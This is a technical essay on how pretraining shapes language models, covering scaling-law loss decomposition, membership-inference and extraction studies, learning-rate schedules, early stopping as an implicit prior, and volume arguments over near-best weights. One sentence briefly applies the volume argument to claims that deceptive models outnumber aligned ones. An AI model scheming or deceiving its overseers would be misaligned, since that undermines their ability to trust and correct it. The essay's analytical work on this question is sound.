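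*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits a model's expected loss on text from the source into the entropy of the source, which is the irreducible loss, and the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Thrampoulidis splits training loss in the same way. A perfect model of the source would have the same average loss on training text and new text.

Single-epoch training is better described as imperfect descent on the loss for new text from the same source than as an unfinished search for a function that fits the training corpus. When a batch is new, the current weights cannot depend on it, so the gradient of its loss is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss on text from that source. On a second pass, the weights already depend on the batch, and the updates begin to favour that sample in particular.

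The "true distribution" is partly a fiction. Madden and colleagues call it a useful abstraction and give the example of an author who writes about flowers seen by the side of the road. A probability based only on the preceding words can't fully describe how the author came to write about them. In pretraining, the distribution also depends on how much code, web text and mathematics the developer mixes together, and those proportions may change during the run.

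Training doesn't produce a model that matches the source of its data, even if that is taken as the ideal. If a model did match the source, the text it generated would be as unpredictable to it, on average, as text written by people. Cao (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared these two quantities in models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Past work had found that the entropy of generated text rises as the text gets longer and its quality falls. Cao found that larger models, despite their lower loss, accumulate this error at nearly the same rate as smaller ones.

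### How the loss divides

The gap between a trained model and the source can be estimated with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of many training runs. The best-known is the one that DeepMind researchers published with Chinchilla in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a fit to more than 400 models, with three terms:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

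*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the estimated irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss that comes from having a finite network, and the third comes from training on a finite number of tokens. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the 2022 fit gives

$$1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.93 \text{ nats per token.}$$

On this estimate, 88% of the loss is irreducible. The model's loss is 0.24 nats higher than that of a perfect model of the source, but about 1.9 nats higher than the lookup table's, which would be close to zero. More tokens could reduce the loss about twice as much as more parameters could.

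Later work gives reasons not to read the formula's terms too literally. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, refitted it to the original Chinchilla data. It described the full dataset well, but its accuracy deteriorated when they fitted it only to runs that used less computation and predicted those that used more. The largest run they predicted took 50 times the computation of any run in the fit.

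The estimated floor is particularly uncertain, because nobody has trained a model that reaches it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lists the choice of irreducible loss among the main sources of uncertainty in its extrapolations. In an extreme case, *Predict before you train* (2026) used the same formula in particle physics, and its fitted floor could lie anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 with almost no change in how well the curve matched the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out the floor badly distorts the estimated exponents. It recommends replacing the three-term formula with a small neural network fitted to the losses.

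Newer estimates of the floor for text don't agree closely either. One fit in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) gives a floor of about 1.86 on Wikipedia, but the coefficient *A* was near 239 with one choice of training runs and above 4 million with another. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) instead extrapolated how loss falls as the context gets longer. For four families of models on the web corpus C4, the limits were between 2.35 and 2.70 nats per token. The same method gave the OLMo family a limit of 2.20 on Wikipedia and 3.28 on poetry.

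These numbers come from different texts and tokenizers, so they don't measure the same quantity. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.334 nats per byte would be about 1.3 nats for a four-byte token, which is below the Chinchilla floor of 1.69, so that floor is not a universal limit. The exact split between irreducible and reducible loss is uncertain, but all the estimates for text are many times larger than the roughly 0.02 that the lookup table would have.

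### The best weights the architecture allows

A defender of the exact-fit picture could drop the table and the source, and define fit as the lowest training loss the network itself can reach. Computers store weights with finite precision, so a network has a finite number of settings, and at least one has the lowest training loss. The best settings may represent more than one hypothesis, and these could behave differently on contexts outside the corpus. The weak point of this defense is the claim that training reaches one of these settings.

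Li and Maddison's model of training helps explain why a run would stop short. It treats the loss as a bowl with many directions, some steep and some nearly flat, and adds four terms:

1. the irreducible loss;
2. the loss from directions that a network of this size lacks;
3. the loss that remains because training has not finished;
4. the loss from noise, since each update uses a limited batch.

The Chinchilla formula corresponds roughly to the first three and uses the number of tokens in place of the number of updates. It has no separate term for noise.

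The third term works like this. With a constant learning rate *γ*, an update reduces the distance from the best value along direction *n* by a factor of 1 − *γλₙ*, where *λₙ* measures how steep the bowl is in that direction. The loss depends on the square of the distance, so after *K* updates the share that remains is

$$(1 - \gamma\lambda_n)^{2K}.$$

After 100 updates, 13% of the original excess loss is left if *γλₙ* is 0.01, and 98% is left if it is 0.0001. In a long run, the parameters get close to their best values along the steep directions early, though noise keeps them from settling there exactly. The rest of the run mostly makes progress along flatter directions, and the parameters will hardly have changed along some of these by the end.

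Li and Maddison's model treats the loss surface as a quadratic bowl with a single lowest point, but a real network's loss surface is not quadratic and may have many lowest points. The model predicted the losses of language models better than the Chinchilla formula did, at up to 1,000 times the computation of the runs used for fitting. This is good evidence for its account of how loss changes with model size, batch size and the number of updates, but weaker evidence about the shape of the real loss surface.

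Measurements of real runs also suggest that models still have considerable room to improve when training ends. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and compared their loss curves with those of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion. In each case, the loss fell quickly for several thousand updates, then abruptly began to fall more slowly, approximately following a power law. For OLMo-7B, which ended with a loss of 2.03, the fitted slope implies that doubling the number of updates would lower the loss by about 3.6%, to roughly 1.96. For the smallest model, doubling the updates would lower the loss by less than 1%.

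So the set of best weights exists, but the finished model is not in it. Whether the model counts as near-best, and whether a set of near-best weights could replace the exact set in an argument, depend on the tolerance allowed.

### Traces of individual passages

A model could fit some of its training text well without this showing in its average loss. One way to check is membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a given passage was in its training data. The simplest attack guesses that any passage with a loss below a set threshold was in the training data. If a model had fitted its corpus closely, this attack would easily succeed.

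*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work, including *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024), and reports that existing membership inference attacks often barely beat guessing in properly controlled tests. Some apparent successes came from tests that compared old training text with newer text, which an attack could tell apart by date.

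Morris and colleagues found that the success of the simple attack varies regularly with the ratio of capacity to data. They used this relationship to choose dataset sizes at which the attack on a 1.5-billion-parameter model should score 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. The observed scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. Extended to models with 100 or more training tokens per parameter, the relationship predicts no detectable difference for the average passage. Morris and colleagues say that all contemporary models are in this range, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 21 tokens per parameter when all its parameters are counted, so the prediction is safer for dense models.

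Failure could also mean that the attack is weak, so Hayes and colleagues used a much stronger one. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the passage in question and some without, then checks which group's losses on the passage the target model's loss resembles. The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on subsets of C4.

The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training passage gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen passage from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For models trained for one epoch at 20 tokens per parameter, AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The 85-million-parameter model was the easiest to attack and the billion-parameter model scored 0.553, so AUC did not rise steadily with size.

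A single update therefore leaves a trace that a determined attacker can sometimes detect, but the model is still far from fitting the text exactly. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 passages that the attack most confidently identified as training text for a 140-million-parameter model, of which 713 were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and computed its probability of producing the next 50. Even for the easiest training passage, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the correct continuation at least once.

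Repeating the text made it easier to identify as training data. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model either once on a full dataset or twice on half of it, with the same total number of tokens. The attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass and 0.744 after two. With the 140-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.573 after the first of ten epochs to 0.797 after the last. These models are much smaller than current ones, and with a fixed amount of data the larger ones were easier to attack, so a very large model with few tokens per parameter might retain more of its training text than the billion-parameter result suggests.

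### Forgetting and zero-sum learning

The trace also depends on when the model saw the passage. In a one-epoch run of the 140-million-parameter model, Hayes and colleagues found that passages from later batches tended to be easier to identify than those from earlier batches, which they describe as more likely to have been "forgotten". But passages within the same batch differed widely, longer ones were often easier to identify, and many predictions changed with the order of the batches.

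In a one-pass run, an early passage affects the weights and then loses some of its influence to later updates. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training crosses out hypotheses that don't fit the data, because the order of the examples makes no difference to which hypotheses remain.

Mircea and colleagues offer an account of what those updates do. They tracked the loss on individual tokens between one point in training and another with twice as many updates, and measured how much the changes cancelled out:

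$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta \ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta \ell_i\right|},$$

where Δℓᵢ is the change in loss on token *i*. If every token improves, *D* is 0. If the gains and losses cancel completely, it is 1. They call training with a high *D* *zero-sum learning*, because improving the predictions for some tokens makes others worse.

During the abrupt slowdown in each loss curve, *D* rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.95, for every 100 nats of change across all tokens, 52.5 are decreases in loss and 47.5 are increases, a net improvement of 5. The average size of the changes also fell, from 0.75 to 0.5 nats, but this slowed improvement only 1.5-fold, while the increase in cancellation slowed it tenfold. Mircea and colleagues attribute the cancellation mostly to the gradients of different tokens coming to point in opposing directions.

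By the later stages of training, nearly half of the movement in per-token loss is upward, even though the overall loss still falls. This cancellation between tokens rules out a simple picture in which each update adds to what the model already fits. It doesn't prove that the model is forgetting particular passages, because a token's loss can rise between two checkpoints for many reasons, and loss can also rise or fall on passages the model has never trained on.

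Larger models slowed down at a lower loss and improved faster afterwards, as we would expect if they had more capacity to meet competing demands. The cancellation should therefore be weaker in larger models, but there is no reason to expect it to disappear when the corpus exceeds the model's capacity by a factor of ten or more.

### Passages that occur many times

Some text is trained on many times in a single pass because the corpus contains many copies of it. A software licence that appears on 100,000 web pages is trained on 100,000 times unless the developer removes the copies. Deduplication catches many of them, but famous quotations, legal boilerplate and pages with small differences can survive. When Morris and colleagues cut documents from an already deduplicated web corpus into 64-token pieces, between 1% and 2% of the pieces were still duplicates, which they had to remove to measure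 extraction properly. After that, models trained on a large enough dataset completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. In those experiments, any passages the models could still recite came from general patterns they had learned rather than from training on those passages.

By contrast, models can often recite word for word the passages that appear many times in the corpus, such as licences. A licence of 1,000 tokens carries about 2,000 bits at the rate assumed earlier, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it would take up the capacity of fewer than 600 parameters. The model has ample capacity for this, and the many repeats give it time to store the text during training.

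On these passages, the different standards for fitting the corpus nearly coincide. Once the first dozen words have identified the licence, almost every copy continues the same way. The lookup table and the true distribution both give the next token a probability close to 1, and a trained model can match them with a loss near zero. An exact fit is therefore possible for contexts that recur often and have one usual continuation. It limits the possible hypotheses only on those contexts, which are a small part of a well-deduplicated corpus.

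## What do the learning-rate schedule and the stopping point decide?

A pretraining run ends without reaching the best weights its network allows. Where it ends depends largely on the size of the updates and the length of the run, both of which the exact-fit picture leaves out. An imaginary model with eleven weights can show their effects.

The example model has eleven weights, and its loss is a quadratic bowl like the one in Li and Maddison's model. A weight at distance *x* from its best value adds ½*hx*² to the loss, where the curvature *h* measures how steeply the bowl rises in that direction. Ten steep weights have a curvature of 1 and start within a few units of their best values. The remaining flat weight has a curvature of 0.001 and starts about 45 units from its best value, which adds 1 nat to the loss. Training uses plain SGD, so the slope measured on each batch differs from the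 true slope *hx* by a random error with variance σ² = 1.

### The noise floor

With a learning rate of η, one update changes the distance to

$$x_{k+1} = (1 - \eta h)\,x_k - \eta\,\xi_k,$$

where *ξ* is the random error. The first term brings the weight closer to its best value, and the second knocks it off course. After enough updates the two effects balance, and the average of *x*², written *V*, is the same before and after an update. The error doesn't depend on the weight's current position, so the variances add:

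$$V = (1-\eta h)^2 V + \eta^2\sigma^2, \quad \text{which gives} \quad V = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{h(2-\eta h)}.$$

The excess loss is ½*hV*, or

$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2(2-\eta h)} \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4} \quad \text{when } \eta h \text{ is small.}$$

The curvature cancels out of the excess loss because a weight in a steep direction jitters over a shorter distance, but each unit of distance raises the loss more. At a learning rate of 0.1, each steep weight has an excess loss of 0.026 nats that further training at the same rate can't remove. At a rate of 0.01, the excess is 0.0025 nats, so cutting the rate tenfold lowers this noise floor about tenfold.

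### Directions that training has not finished

Li and Maddison's factor of 1 − *ηh* per update is close to exp(−*ηh*), so over a whole run the weight covers, on average, a fraction

$$1 - e^{-ht}$$

of the way to its best value, where *t* is the sum of the learning rates of all the updates. A thousand updates at a rate of 0.1 give *t* = 100. By then the steep weights have covered practically all of the distance and the flat weight only 9.5% of it.

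A high learning rate therefore makes more progress along the flat direction, while a low rate leaves less noise in the steep directions. The table compares three learning-rate schedules over 1,000 updates. It omits the noise in the flat direction, which adds less than 0.005 nats.

| Learning rate | *t* | Flat distance covered | Excess loss, flat weight | Excess loss, ten steep weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
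| 0.1 throughout | 100 | 9.5% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.01 throughout | 10 | 1.0% | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 for 800 updates, then 0.01 for 200 | 82 | 7.9% | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

The third run has the lowest final loss, although after 800 updates its loss is 1.12 and the low-rate run's is 1.01. Nearly all of its late improvement comes from noise shrinking in the steep directions. The three runs have the same data, starting weights and number of updates, but they produce three different models.

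The losses in the table are averages over the noise, so a single run can differ from them by chance. At a constant rate of 0.1, the flat weight moves an average of about 4 units towards its best value. The standard deviation is 3 units, because almost nothing pulls the weight back when random errors move it. A second run on a different sample of text from the same source could easily end 3 or 4 units away from the first. That would change the flat weight's loss by roughly 0.12 to 0.16 nats, which is more than the gap between the first two rows of the table.

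### Stopping early as a stronger prior

When a weight has covered only part of the distance, the effect is much like that of a prior favouring its starting point. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) makes this precise for linear models by comparing gradient descent from zero with ridge regression, which adds a penalty of *λ* times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, which is narrower when *λ* is larger. Ridge regression covers a fraction *h*/(*h* + *λ*) of the distance in each direction.

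No choice of *λ* makes the two fractions agree for every curvature, but *λ* = 1/*t* brings them close. At *t* = 100, gradient descent covers almost all of the distance when the curvature is 1, 63% when it is 0.01 and 9.5% when it is 0.001. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.01 covers 99%, 50% and 9.1% for the same curvatures. Ali and colleagues proved that with *λ* = 1/*t*, the expected squared error of the weights under gradient descent is at most 1.69 times that under ridge regression, wherever training stops. If each method uses its best setting and the errors are averaged over a prior with no preferred direction, the ratio is at most 1.22.

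They also found the penalty that reproduces early stopping exactly. It differs by direction:

$$q(h) = \frac{h}{e^{ht} - 1}.$$

This penalty is close to 1/*t* for very flat directions and practically zero for steep ones. At *t* = 100, it is 0.0095 for the flat weight in the example and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for a steep one. Halving the run roughly doubles the penalty on the flattest directions.

As *t* grows without limit, the penalty disappears in every direction with any curvature. Only directions that the data don't constrain at all keep their starting values, so the prior only determines which of the equally well-fitting solutions training reaches. This is the exact-fit picture. If training stops sooner, the prior also outweighs the data in directions where the evidence is weak, and how weak it has to be depends on *t*. Anyone who treats inductive bias as a fixed prior therefore has to specify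 how long training lasts.

The theorem covers least squares with infinitely small steps, no gradient noise and one fixed dataset, so 1/*t* does not measure the prior in a language model. The qualitative lesson holds under much weaker assumptions, because any method that learns some directions slowly will leave them near their starting values in a short run.

### Two reasons to stop

Machine-learning researchers were already using early stopping to prevent overfitting by 1989. Ali and colleagues give the expected squared error of a weight in one direction as

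$$x_0^2\, e^{-2ht} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\frac{(1-e^{-ht})^2}{h},$$

where *x*₀ is the initial distance, *n* the number of training examples and σ² the noise in their labels. The first term falls as training continues. The second rises, because the learner gradually fits the accidental errors in its *n* examples. Somewhere between the two there is a best time to stop, and a developer can find it by watching for the held-out loss to turn upward.

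Pretraining runs usually end because the developer runs out of money, time or suitable text. Held-out loss can keep falling until then, since one-pass training has no fixed sample to overfit and the noise floor depends on the learning rate rather than on the number of updates. Soofi S's developers extended their planned run because the loss was still dropping. The stopping point acts as a prior in these runs too, but its strength results from the budget, not from a choice about what the model should learn. Overfitting becomes a reason to stop again when developers repeat their data.

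The budget also affects a run long before it ends, because it helps to determine the best learning rate. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained mixture-of-experts models with between 550 million and 3 billion parameters at several constant rates, for about 120 billion tokens each. They extrapolated the losses to longer runs and fitted a formula for the best rate:

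$$\eta^* = 38.46 \cdot N^{-0.222} \cdot D^{-0.351},$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Ten times as much data lowers the best rate to 45% of its former value, and ten times as many parameters lower it to 60%. The quadratic example suggests why a longer run favours a lower rate. It has more updates in which to cover the flat directions, so it can afford smaller steps and less noise. Two developers who follow the formula with the same network and corpus will therefore train differently from the first update if one of them plans to stop later.

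### How developers lower the rate

Until recently, most developers used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave from the start of training to the planned end, so they had to fix the length of the run in advance. A *warmup-stable-decay* (WSD) schedule raises the rate briefly at the start, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it near the end. According to Zhou and colleagues, large pretraining projects have adopted WSD mainly because the developer can start the decay at any point in the constant phase, which may last for weeks or months.

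*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a variant of the learning-rate schedule with a second constant phase at the end. After 2,000 warmup updates, the developers held the rate high, lowered it tenfold along a cosine curve, and then held it at the lower value.

| Part of the run | Learning rate | Share of updates | Share of summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to 28 trillion tokens | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ after warmup | 62% | 80% |
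| 28 to 40 trillion tokens | falls to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 27% | 19% |
| 40 to 45 trillion tokens | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 11% | 1% |

The last 5 trillion tokens added little to the run's summed learning rate. If DeepSeek's network behaved like the quadratic example, training on those tokens would have made little progress along the flattest directions and would mostly have reduced the noise in the steeper ones. *DeepSeek-V4* reports similar schedules for the two earlier models, with the learning rate constant for most of training and a tenfold cosine decay near the end. The peak rate was 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for V4-Flash and 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ for V4-Pro.

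A drop in loss near the end of such a run may not come from the learning rate alone. DeepSeek lengthened V4.1-Flash's training sequences from 64,000 to a million tokens after 34 trillion tokens of training, halfway through the decay, and the Soofi S developers changed their data mixture as they began to lower the rate. Controlled experiments are needed to separate the effects of these changes.

### The river valley

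In such experiments, the loss under a WSD schedule stays higher than under a cosine schedule for most of the run, then falls sharply during the decay and often finishes lower. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* by picturing the loss surface as a river valley, with steep sides and a river at the bottom that slopes gently downward. At each point on the river, the gradient of the loss points along the direction in which the surface curves least. A high learning rate makes the weights bounce between the hillsides while they travel quickly downstream, and lowering the rate lets them settle towards the river.

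Their theorem for the constant-learning-rate phase splits the expected loss into the height of the river and an extra hillside term. Progress along the river is proportional to the summed learning rate, and the hillside term is proportional to ησ² and to the number of steep directions. The hillside term's constant is ½ per direction, compared with ¼ in the quadratic example. During the decay, this term shrinks in proportion to the current learning rate while the weights continue downstream. The proof assumes plain SGD, a straight river and noise only across the valley, so its setting is close to the quadratic example with its one flat direction.

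Wen and colleagues tested the river-valley picture on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They trained it at a constant learning rate for 25 billion tokens, then measured the loss along the straight line between the weights at 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss was lower between the two checkpoints than at either end, as it would be if they lay on opposite sides of a valley. The researchers also started again from the 20-billion-token checkpoint and lowered the rate over the next 5 billion tokens. The loss fell smoothly along the line from that checkpoint to the final one. Both results fit the picture, though each covers only one line through a space with 124 million dimensions.

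Wen and colleagues suggest that the steep directions come from text that is hard to predict. In the one-weight cat model, for example, the curvature of the log loss is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of "mat". If half of the training sentences end in "mat" and half in "sofa", the best *p* is 0.5 and the curvature is 0.25. If 99% end in "mat", the best *p* is 0.99 and the curvature is only 0.0099. Wen and colleagues proved the general version for a simple model that learns the distribution of residents' names in each of several cities.

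They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences about such residents, once with a constant rate and once with a decaying one. Decay tended to help more on cities with less predictable names (rank correlation 0.39). The run with decay had a lower loss overall but a slightly higher loss on the most predictable cities. If this also happens in pretraining, the schedule affects which parts of the text a model predicts well, and some of that difference doesn't show up in the average loss.

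The timing of the decay can matter too. In tests with models of 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues found little difference between spending 8% and 12% of the run on decay. But when they began the decay of a 100-million-parameter model just after a chance spike in its loss, the effect of the spike persisted, and the final held-out loss was 0.02 nats higher than in a run that began its decay slightly earlier.

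### Functional scaling laws

The river valley explains the shape of the loss curve but doesn't tell a developer when to start the decay. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula that predicts the whole curve from the schedule. They studied one-pass SGD on a form of linear regression with many directions, whose curvatures fall off as a power law. For a network large enough that its size isn't the limit, the excess loss after *k* updates is, up to constant factors,

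$$S(t_k) + \sum_{j<k} K(t_k - t_j)\,\eta_j^2.$$

Here *t* is the summed learning rate, as before, and *S* is the loss from what the model has not yet learned. Each update adds noise in proportion to the square of its learning rate, and *K* is the share of that noise that remains after later updates. In a single direction of the quadratic example, both *S* and *K* shrink as exp(−2*ht*). Their sums over many directions, from steep to nearly flat, shrink much more slowly, as powers of *t*.

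Li and colleagues model the noise more realistically than the quadratic example does, showing that the variance in each direction is roughly proportional to the curvature there. The example uses the same variance in every direction, so its total noise floor would rise with each added weight, which makes little sense for a network with billions of weights.

The formula closely matched the average of 1,000 simulated regression runs under a cosine schedule, a WSD-like schedule and one that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. Li and colleagues also used it to fit and predict the loss curves of language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, both dense and mixture-of-experts. A good fit to these curves means that summed learning rate and fading noise help predict loss. It is weaker evidence that a transformer's weights move as the regression model's do, since other mechanisms could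 produce the same curve.

*Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026), by Li, Wang and colleagues, uses the formula to find the best schedule for a run of fixed length. That schedule depends on an exponent *s*, which is smaller for harder tasks, and an exponent *q*, which describes how quickly the curvatures fall off. If *s* is greater than 1 − 1/*q*, the rate should start to fall at once. If *s* is smaller, the best schedule resembles WSD, with the highest stable rate for most of the run and a decay at the end. Hard tasks need so much summed learning rate that the reduction in noise from lowering the rate early doesn't make up for the lost progress.

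For example, a task with *s* = 0.5 and *q* = 3 counts as hard. A hundred times as much data would cut its excess loss about tenfold under the best schedule, but only 4.6-fold under the best constant rate. The decay phase's share of the run would fall to about 63% of its former value.

The paper also shows that the shape of the schedule has to depend on the length of the run. If a developer makes the rate fall the same way with each update in runs of every length, the loss improves more slowly with added data than it could, even if the developer retunes the starting rate for each length. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run therefore differs from the model that a well-planned shorter run would have produced from the same text.

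The neural-network tests of this theory used small networks on other tasks. A two-layer network learning a smooth curve did best when the rate fell from the start, and one learning a more jagged curve did best when the decay took up half of the run. In image classification, a network that only had to separate animals from everything else did best when decay began straight after warmup, while one that had to tell 100 classes apart did best when decay took up 40% of the training after warmup. The image networks trained for five epochs, whereas the theory assumes a single pass, and each result was an average of only three runs. The pattern agrees with the prediction, but these tests don't show where pretraining on text falls between easy and hard.

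### What changes with Adam or Muon

Language-model developers rarely use plain SGD, whose updates shrink as the gradient shrinks. With Adam, its common variant AdamW, and Muon, the learning rate largely sets the size of each step. Adam and AdamW divide each weight's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. Muon, which DeepSeek uses for most weights, evens out the update across the directions of each weight matrix. Zhou and colleagues found that the typical size of AdamW's updates, before multiplication by the learning rate, stayed near 0.2 for long periods and was similar across layers. DeepSeek rescales Muon's updates to a typical size of 0.18 so that it can reuse learning rates tuned for AdamW.

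Dividing by the gradient's typical size can greatly speed up learning in flat directions. If the variance of the gradient noise in each direction equals the curvature *h*, and noise makes up most of each measured gradient, this means dividing by √*h*. The fraction of the distance covered then becomes 1 − exp(−√*h* *t*). For the flat weight at *t* = 100, that raises the fraction from 9.5% to 96%. The noise floor remains proportional to the learning rate, so a tenfold decay still cuts it about tenfold. The calculation treats each weight as a separate direction and ignores momentum, so it shows only that the optimizer can change which directions remain unfinished. For the same reason, the sum of the learning rates in the V4.1-Flash run, about 90, isn't comparable to *t* in the SGD example.

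Weight decay also changes the implied prior. DeepSeek sets it to 0.1 for both AdamW and Muon, so each update shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to a tenth of the learning rate. Over the V4.1-Flash run, this alone would reduce the initial weights to about exp(−9), or a ten-thousandth, of their original size. The comparison with ridge regression puts the prior's centre at the starting weights, which Ali and colleagues set to zero. In DeepSeek's run, almost nothing of the starting weights remains in the final weights, and they affect the finished model mainly by influencing the path that training takes.

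### Different models with the same loss

Two schedules can produce different models with the same loss. In the quadratic example, the run with a constant rate of 0.01 finishes 1,000 updates with an excess loss of about 1.01. A run at a rate of 0.1 reaches the same loss after about 1,490 updates, but its flat weight has covered 14% of the distance, compared with 1% in the first run. The second model has learned more along the flat direction, but its extra noise cancels the resulting reduction in loss.

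Wen and colleagues found a difference of this kind in real language models. They trained 600-million-parameter models for 50 billion tokens, under either a cosine schedule or a simplified WSD schedule, and the two finished with similar held-out loss. They then trained each model for another 50 billion tokens, trying both schedules for this second half. The model that had started with WSD reached a lower loss under either schedule. When both halves used the same type of schedule, the WSD run finished about 0.04 nats lower. For comparison, across all their model sizes and budgets, the largest gap between simplified WSD and a cosine schedule planned for the same budget was 0.006 nats.

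Wen and colleagues suspect that training too long at a low learning rate does hidden damage to a model's ability to keep learning. In the river-valley picture, the two models could also have the same loss at different points along the river. Either way, the schedule changed something that didn't show up in the loss. The experiment measured how well the models continued to learn, not whether they would respond differently to the same prompt.

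## Can a looser set or a weighted set take its place?

A network that doesn't reach its best weights may still come close to them, and a Bayesian can rank hypotheses by how well they predict without requiring any of them to fit the data exactly. Under either idea, we could still say that training chooses from a space of hypotheses. The mathematics behind both is well developed, but it is harder to show that a one-pass training run satisfies its assumptions.

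### The near-best set

The near-best set contains every weight setting whose loss is within a stated tolerance, ε, of a reference loss. The obvious reference is the lowest loss the architecture can reach, but nobody knows it for a large language model. The tolerance must be large enough to include the finished model. In Chinchilla's fitted scaling law, the finite amount of training text accounts for 0.16 nats of loss per token, which suggests a tolerance of roughly that size. For OLMo-7B, doubling the number of updates would have lowered the loss by an estimated 0.07 nats, so the tolerance would have to be at least that large.

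Very different models fit within such a tolerance. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that can't add might give the right answer a probability of 0.01, so its loss on each of these tokens is 4.6 nats higher than that of a model that is certain of the answer. This raises its average loss by less than 0.0005 nats. A near-best set with a tolerance of 0.1 therefore contains both models that can add and models that can't.

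A defender of this view would judge which kind of model training is likely to produce by comparing how much of the set each kind occupies. The usual measure is volume, the probability that weights drawn at random from a prior fall in a given region. Mingard and colleagues in effect compared these volumes for digit classifiers, where the set consisted of those with perfect training accuracy.

Near a minimum, the volume of weights within the tolerance shrinks roughly as a power of the tolerance:

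$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives two small examples. If the loss is *w*², the weights with a loss of at most ε lie between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is ½. If there are two weights and the loss is *a*²*b*², the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form two crossing lines. In the square from −1 to 1, the region with a loss below 0.0001 has an area of 0.22, compared with only 0.0003 for the bowl *a*² + *b*². The crossing lines again give a λ of ½, with a slowly growing logarithmic factor, while the bowl has a λ of 1. When λ is smaller, the set of near-best weights shrinks more slowly as ε decreases.

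Suppose two classes of model, A and B, have the same minimum loss, but A has volume ε and B has volume 100ε³.

| Tolerance | Volume of class A | Volume of class B | Larger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | B, by a factor of 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Equal |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | A, by a factor of 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | A, by a factor of 10,000 |

Class B covers a broad region of fairly good weights but includes few very good ones. Which class is more numerous therefore depends on the tolerance chosen. Arguments that deceptive models outnumber aligned ones among good performers also depend on this choice.

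In large networks, the ratio of two classes' volumes depends much more strongly on the tolerance. If their exponents differ by 1,000, halving the tolerance changes the ratio by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. The power law is also exact only as the tolerance approaches zero, and a tolerance of 0.1 nats may be too large for it to hold.

A high exponent λ also means that a random draw from the near-best set would almost always have nearly the worst loss the tolerance allows. The share of the set with less than half the permitted excess loss is 2^(−λ), which is practically zero if λ is 1,000. A defender of the theory can choose a tolerance that makes this loss match the finished model's, but the model's loss is then an input to the theory. Explaining why the run ended at that loss still requires an account of training.

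### Weighting hypotheses by likelihood

Bayesian updating never required an exact fit. Its general rule multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis by the probability the hypothesis gave to the data:

$$P(f \mid S) \propto P(f)\,e^{-nL(f)},$$

where *n* is the number of tokens in the training set *S* and *L(f)* is the average loss of *f* on them. Deleting every hypothesis that makes an error, as in the example of the coloured shapes, is the special case in which every hypothesis is certain of all its answers.

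Contradictory examples cause no difficulty when hypotheses are probabilistic. The two cat sentences, for example, end in "mat" and "sofa". A hypothesis that gives each word a probability of 0.5 gives the pair a probability of 0.25, while one that gives "mat" 0.9 and "sofa" 0.1 gives the pair 0.09. The data favour the first hypothesis by 2.8 to 1, but both remain possible.

A prior preference can be large and still count for little in the end. Suppose one hypothesis has a prior advantage of 1,000 bits, which makes it 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as a rival before any data arrive. In natural logarithms, this is 693 nats. If its loss is 0.001 nats per token higher than the rival's, the two draw level after

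$$\frac{693}{0.001} = 693{,}000 \text{ tokens.}$$

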